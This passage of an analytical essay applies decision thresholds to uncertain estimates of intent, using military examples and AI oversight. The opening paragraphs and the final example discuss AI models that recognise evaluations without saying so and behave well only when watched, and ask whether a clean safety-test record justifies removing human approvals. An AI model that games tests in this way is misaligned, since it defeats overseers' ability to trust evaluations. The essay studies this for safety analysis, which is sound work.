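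Counting how often models mention being tested doesn't show how often they recognise a test. A falling count could mean that models recognise fewer tests or just that they mention them less, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) points out. On MASK prompts, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six models. Yet when Smith and colleagues asked several Google models directly about such prompts, the newer and larger ones mostly doubted that they came from real use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The two studies used different models, and the question itself may have raised suspicion, but a model's silence about a test is still weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

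Researchers can instead try to read this awareness from the model's activations. To check such methods, they need to know when a model has recognised a test, so Donnelly and colleagues trained one to add a marker to its answer whenever it did. The marker mostly tracked whether the situation looked like an evaluation. This makes it useful as ground truth, though again the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

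Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic's researchers look for activations associated with unspoken test awareness, suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model behaves just as well afterwards, its good behaviour probably did not depend on recognising the test, as long as the researchers suppressed test awareness and nothing else. But such interventions can have other effects. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

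A model that knows it is being watched has more reason to behave well, so misbehaviour in a test can be informative even when good behaviour is not. By September 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had written in a risk report that August that it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

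## When is an intent estimate good enough to act on?

Whether a "low" risk of catastrophe calls for action depends on how much damage the catastrophe would do and what it would take to prevent. Similarly, when an army is at the border, a 10% chance of invasion might justify calling up the reserves but not bombing that army's barracks.

Let p be the probability that the target is hostile. C is the cost of acting against a target that turns out to be innocent, and L is the loss that acting prevents if the target is hostile. Acting wastes C with probability 1 − p, and doing nothing loses L with probability p. Acting is therefore better on average when

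pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If calling up the reserves costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. A general can therefore be right to call up the reserves even when an attack is unlikely.

L includes only the loss that acting would prevent. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example that assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a treated one and 5 to treating a healthy person. Treatment prevents a loss of 80 rather than 95, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. Similarly, if an army would lose the first battle even with its reserves in place, L is small, and calling them up requires a higher probability of attack.

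### Would a different assumption about deception change the decision?

Suppose a crisis has raised the probability of attack to 40%, and the border then goes quiet. The border is quiet in 90% of peaceful periods but before only 3% of attacks by an army that prepares openly. If an army conceals its preparations, the border looks the same as in peacetime. An analyst who assumes that 63% of attackers conceal their preparations would therefore report a 30% chance of attack.

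| Share of attackers that conceal | Probability of attack after quiet | Better choice with a 10% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | Leave the reserves at home |
| One in seven | 10% | Either |
| A quarter | 15% | Call them up |
| 63% | 30% | Call them up |
| All | 40% | Call them up |

The reported 30% is three times the threshold, but it doesn't settle the choice if the analyst has no idea how common concealment is, because the probability of attack could then be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If the analyst finds good evidence that at least a quarter of attackers conceal their plans, the range narrows to between 15% and 40%. That whole range is above the threshold, so calling up the reserves is the better choice, and the general doesn't need a more precise estimate to make it.

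The quickest way to run this test is to find the point where the decision changes. Here the analyst only has to judge whether more than one attacker in seven conceals, which is much easier than estimating the exact share. The same test works for other assumptions, such as the probability that the target planted a particular sighting.

If there is good evidence for how plausible each assumption is, the analyst should weight the results by plausibility and average them, and the general should act on the average. But the target chooses how much to conceal, so the weights may be little more than guesses. When they are, a range of estimates that crosses the threshold for acting is a reason to look for evidence about concealment first.

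If there is no time to look, the general can compare the two possible mistakes. If the true probability is 2%, calling up the reserves raises the average loss by 0.8 compared with leaving them at home. If it is 40%, leaving them at home raises the average loss by 3 compared with calling them up. A general who can't say which probability is more plausible therefore has some reason to call them up.

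### Acting on intent, on capability, or a little at a time

Acting on the best estimate puts defences where they seem most needed, which matters to a country that can't guard against everything its neighbours could do. But a target can influence the estimate, or learn the threshold for action and stay just below it.

Some scholars think estimates of intent are too weak for this policy. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2015) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable basis for judging what it intends. *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016) challenges this view. Rosato mainly attacks the idea that great powers can reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions, and a general with a 10% threshold doesn't need a confident conclusion. But if behaviour revealed nothing about intent, the general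 could do no better than use the base rate.

The alternative to relying on an intent estimate is to prepare for what the target could do, whatever it intends. Military strength usually changes more slowly than intentions. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even leaders who are content with the status quo can't bind their successors. A defence based on the target's capabilities still works after its government changes.

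It is also expensive and can create the danger it is meant to prevent. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade.

The security dilemma raises C, the loss from acting against an innocent target. Suppose calling up the reserves has a 5% chance of frightening a peaceful neighbour into a war with a loss of 20. This adds 1 to C, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%. If the chance is 20%, C becomes 5 and the threshold 36%. An estimate of between 15% and 40% would then no longer settle the choice, because the threshold falls inside that range. The neighbour may also respond by moving its own troops, which the general could easily mistake for proof of hostile intent. RYAN's false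 alarms were dangerous partly because Soviet precautions could have alarmed NATO in the same way.

Planning for the worst can make a peaceful outcome hard to imagine. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that argued for building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

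The security dilemma is weaker when defence is easier than attack and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A minefield on one's own side of the border threatens a neighbour less than a new tank division does. Jervis notes that bars on a window alarm only criminals. Limits on how many files one employee can copy have a similar effect, so the problem is milder still inside a company.

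A third policy is to take small steps that are easy to reverse while gathering more evidence. Suppose the general can cancel leave and move ammunition forward. This costs 0.2 if the neighbour is peaceful, and prevents two-thirds of the loss if it attacks. The average costs are then:

| Probability of attack | Do nothing | Small step | Call up the reserves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
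| 10% | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 2.70 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 3.60 | 1.32 | 0.60 |

The general should now do nothing below about 3%, take the small step between about 3% and 21%, and call up the reserves above that. An estimate between 15% and 40% still rules out doing nothing, but it no longer determines which response is best, because the range includes the 21% threshold. A gradual response can also be hard for a target to exploit, as with the defender that sends units only where the target makes new progress.

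Some states can't safely wait for clearer evidence of intent. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could let an aggressor show its intentions and still have time to stop it. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger by then. A state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign, so spending on resilience also gives it more time to get the estimate right.

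Waiting also gives a hostile target more time to prepare, and people may learn to ignore a long series of small alarms. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* models a forecaster whose audience may not heed every warning. With costs like the general's, the best threshold is 10% if people always comply. If the share of warnings they heed only matches the share that usually come true, and forecasts of every probability are equally common, the paper's formula gives a best threshold of about 37%. Real forecasts of war mostly give low probabilities, so the exact figure means little, but an office that sounds frequent alarms should count lost attention as part of C.

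*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that the alliance agree on its response triggers before a crisis and use more varied sources of early warning. Agreeing in advance prevents paralysis when there are only minutes to decide, but an adversary that learns the triggers may be able to avoid setting them off.

### What should the decision maker hear?

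*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions when they report an estimate, and to explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong. They must also consider other explanations, particularly when an unlikely event would do great harm, and describe weaknesses in their sources, including possible deception. Where appropriate, they should name the signs that would change their judgment.

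The directive gives analysts fixed terms for ranges of probability. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. The general's 10% threshold falls within the first range, so if a report calls an attack "very unlikely", the general can't tell whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Anyone with a threshold should ask for a number.

Analysts must also keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the judgment, which depends on how good its basis is. The directive forbids putting both in one sentence because readers confuse them. In an example from a National Intelligence University paper, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this judgment is moderate. Writing that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low makes no sense,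 because weak evidence can't support near-certainty.

According to the same paper, agencies never agreed on what confidence levels mean. For example, only some considered possible deception when setting them. Senior officials found the inconsistency confusing. A range of probabilities under different assumptions is more useful than a label like "low confidence", because the general can see from the range whether the probability might be on the other side of the threshold.

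The directive doesn't specifically ask how a program has performed against targets that conceal their plans. For the quiet border, a report that included this might read:

> The probability of attack is about 30%, assuming that 63% of attackers conceal their preparations. It would fall below 10% only if fewer than one in seven did. The main alternative is that the neighbour was bluffing and has stopped. Our confidence in the estimate is low because the neighbour controls what our observers can see from the road and may know when our satellites pass, and because nobody has tested the forecasting program on an army that was hiding its plans. A delivery of fresh blood to the field hospitals would raise the probability sharply.

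### How people use a machine's advice

People may give such a report too much weight, especially if it comes from a machine. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

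In one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 44% of the time, and those who could ask for advice declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised the average confidence score from 30 to 76. Financial incentives helped only a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they declined 8% of the time with AI available and 41% without it.

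The participants may have been reasonable to trust the AI, because people have good reason to trust an assistant that is usually right, and they couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. A decision maker facing a deceptive target is in much the same position, relying on a program that is usually right but is wrong about the day the target has prepared for.

Training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young civilians who had attended university. The civilians came from the nine-country sample in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly, then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.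 On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for civilians.

The cadets also considered the advisor's test record. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. The test record made almost no difference to the civilians. This is a good reason to put the test record in the report, at least for readers trained to use it.

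But the cadets started out better at the task and took part three years after the civilians, so training may not explain the whole difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A person who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that an experiment can't measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

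An online fact-checking experiment gives better evidence that people can trust machines too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people. This would be a bad policy against a target that plants false evidence, because successful deception would make the AI confident in wrong answers that no person would then check.

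### Decision support in today's armies

These problems matter more as armies adopt such systems. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that every US combatant command had licences for Maven by early 2026, and that 20 people using it did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They propose using similar systems to resupply artillery units with ammunition. That seems a promising use, since most of the data concern the army's own guns and trucks rather than an enemy trying to deceive it.

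Predicting an enemy's decisions is harder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that a question like "What will the enemy do?" involves uncertainty that no system can remove. It advises commanders to set out in advance when and where their staff may use a system, and to adjust these limits as the risks change. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), cites research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few models of military operations have ever been adequately validated. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover systems that only analyse intelligence or recommend targets.

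*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) suggests a way to trust systems that nobody can fully explain. Several independently developed AIs would analyse the same problem, and their advice would reach the commander only if they agreed. If they disagreed, human reviewers would step in. The idea comes from artillery crews, who fire only when separate calculations of the aim match.

Checking whether several AIs agree would catch many ordinary errors. But an enemy can feed all the AIs the same false evidence, whereas an artillery target doesn't interfere with the gun crew's calculations. The AIs' agreement would then be little evidence that their estimate is correct.

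### One estimate to act on and one to set aside

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its neighbour will attack. Calling up the reserves would still do 1 unit of harm, including the risk of provoking the neighbour, and would prevent a loss of 9 units. Because 5% is below the 10% threshold, the government leaves the reserves at home. It then learns that fresh blood supplies have reached field hospitals across the border. Observers see this before 60% of attacks by armies that prepare openly, before 20% of attacks by armies that conceal their preparations, and in 5% of peaceful periods.

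The probability of attack rises to 39% if no attackers conceal their plans and to 17% if they all do. Both are above the threshold, so the government should call up its reserves. It should also consider whether the neighbour sent the blood only to frighten it. If such bluffs meant that blood arrived in 8% of peaceful periods, the probability of attack would still be at least 11%. The decision would change only if blood arrived in more than about 9.5% of peaceful periods, assuming every attacker conceals, or more than about 28%, assuming none does.

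In the second case, a company uses an AI model to maintain its security systems, and staff approve every change the model makes, which the company would like to stop doing. Keeping the approvals costs 1 if the model is harmless and prevents a loss of 199 if it has a hostile plan, so they are worth keeping as long as the probability of such a plan is above 0.5%. The company initially estimates that probability at 2%, and the model then passes 100 safety tests.

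If a hostile model would behave like the one in the previous section, which misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it thinks are real and recognises 41 of the tests at random, the probability falls to 0.004%. If it would recognise every test in which it might otherwise misbehave, the probability stays at 2%. The decision changes if about one in four hostile models could do this, and the company has no good way of knowing whether that many could. The clean record is therefore not enough reason to drop the approvals, although a hundred clean results on tests that the model couldn't tell from real work would be.
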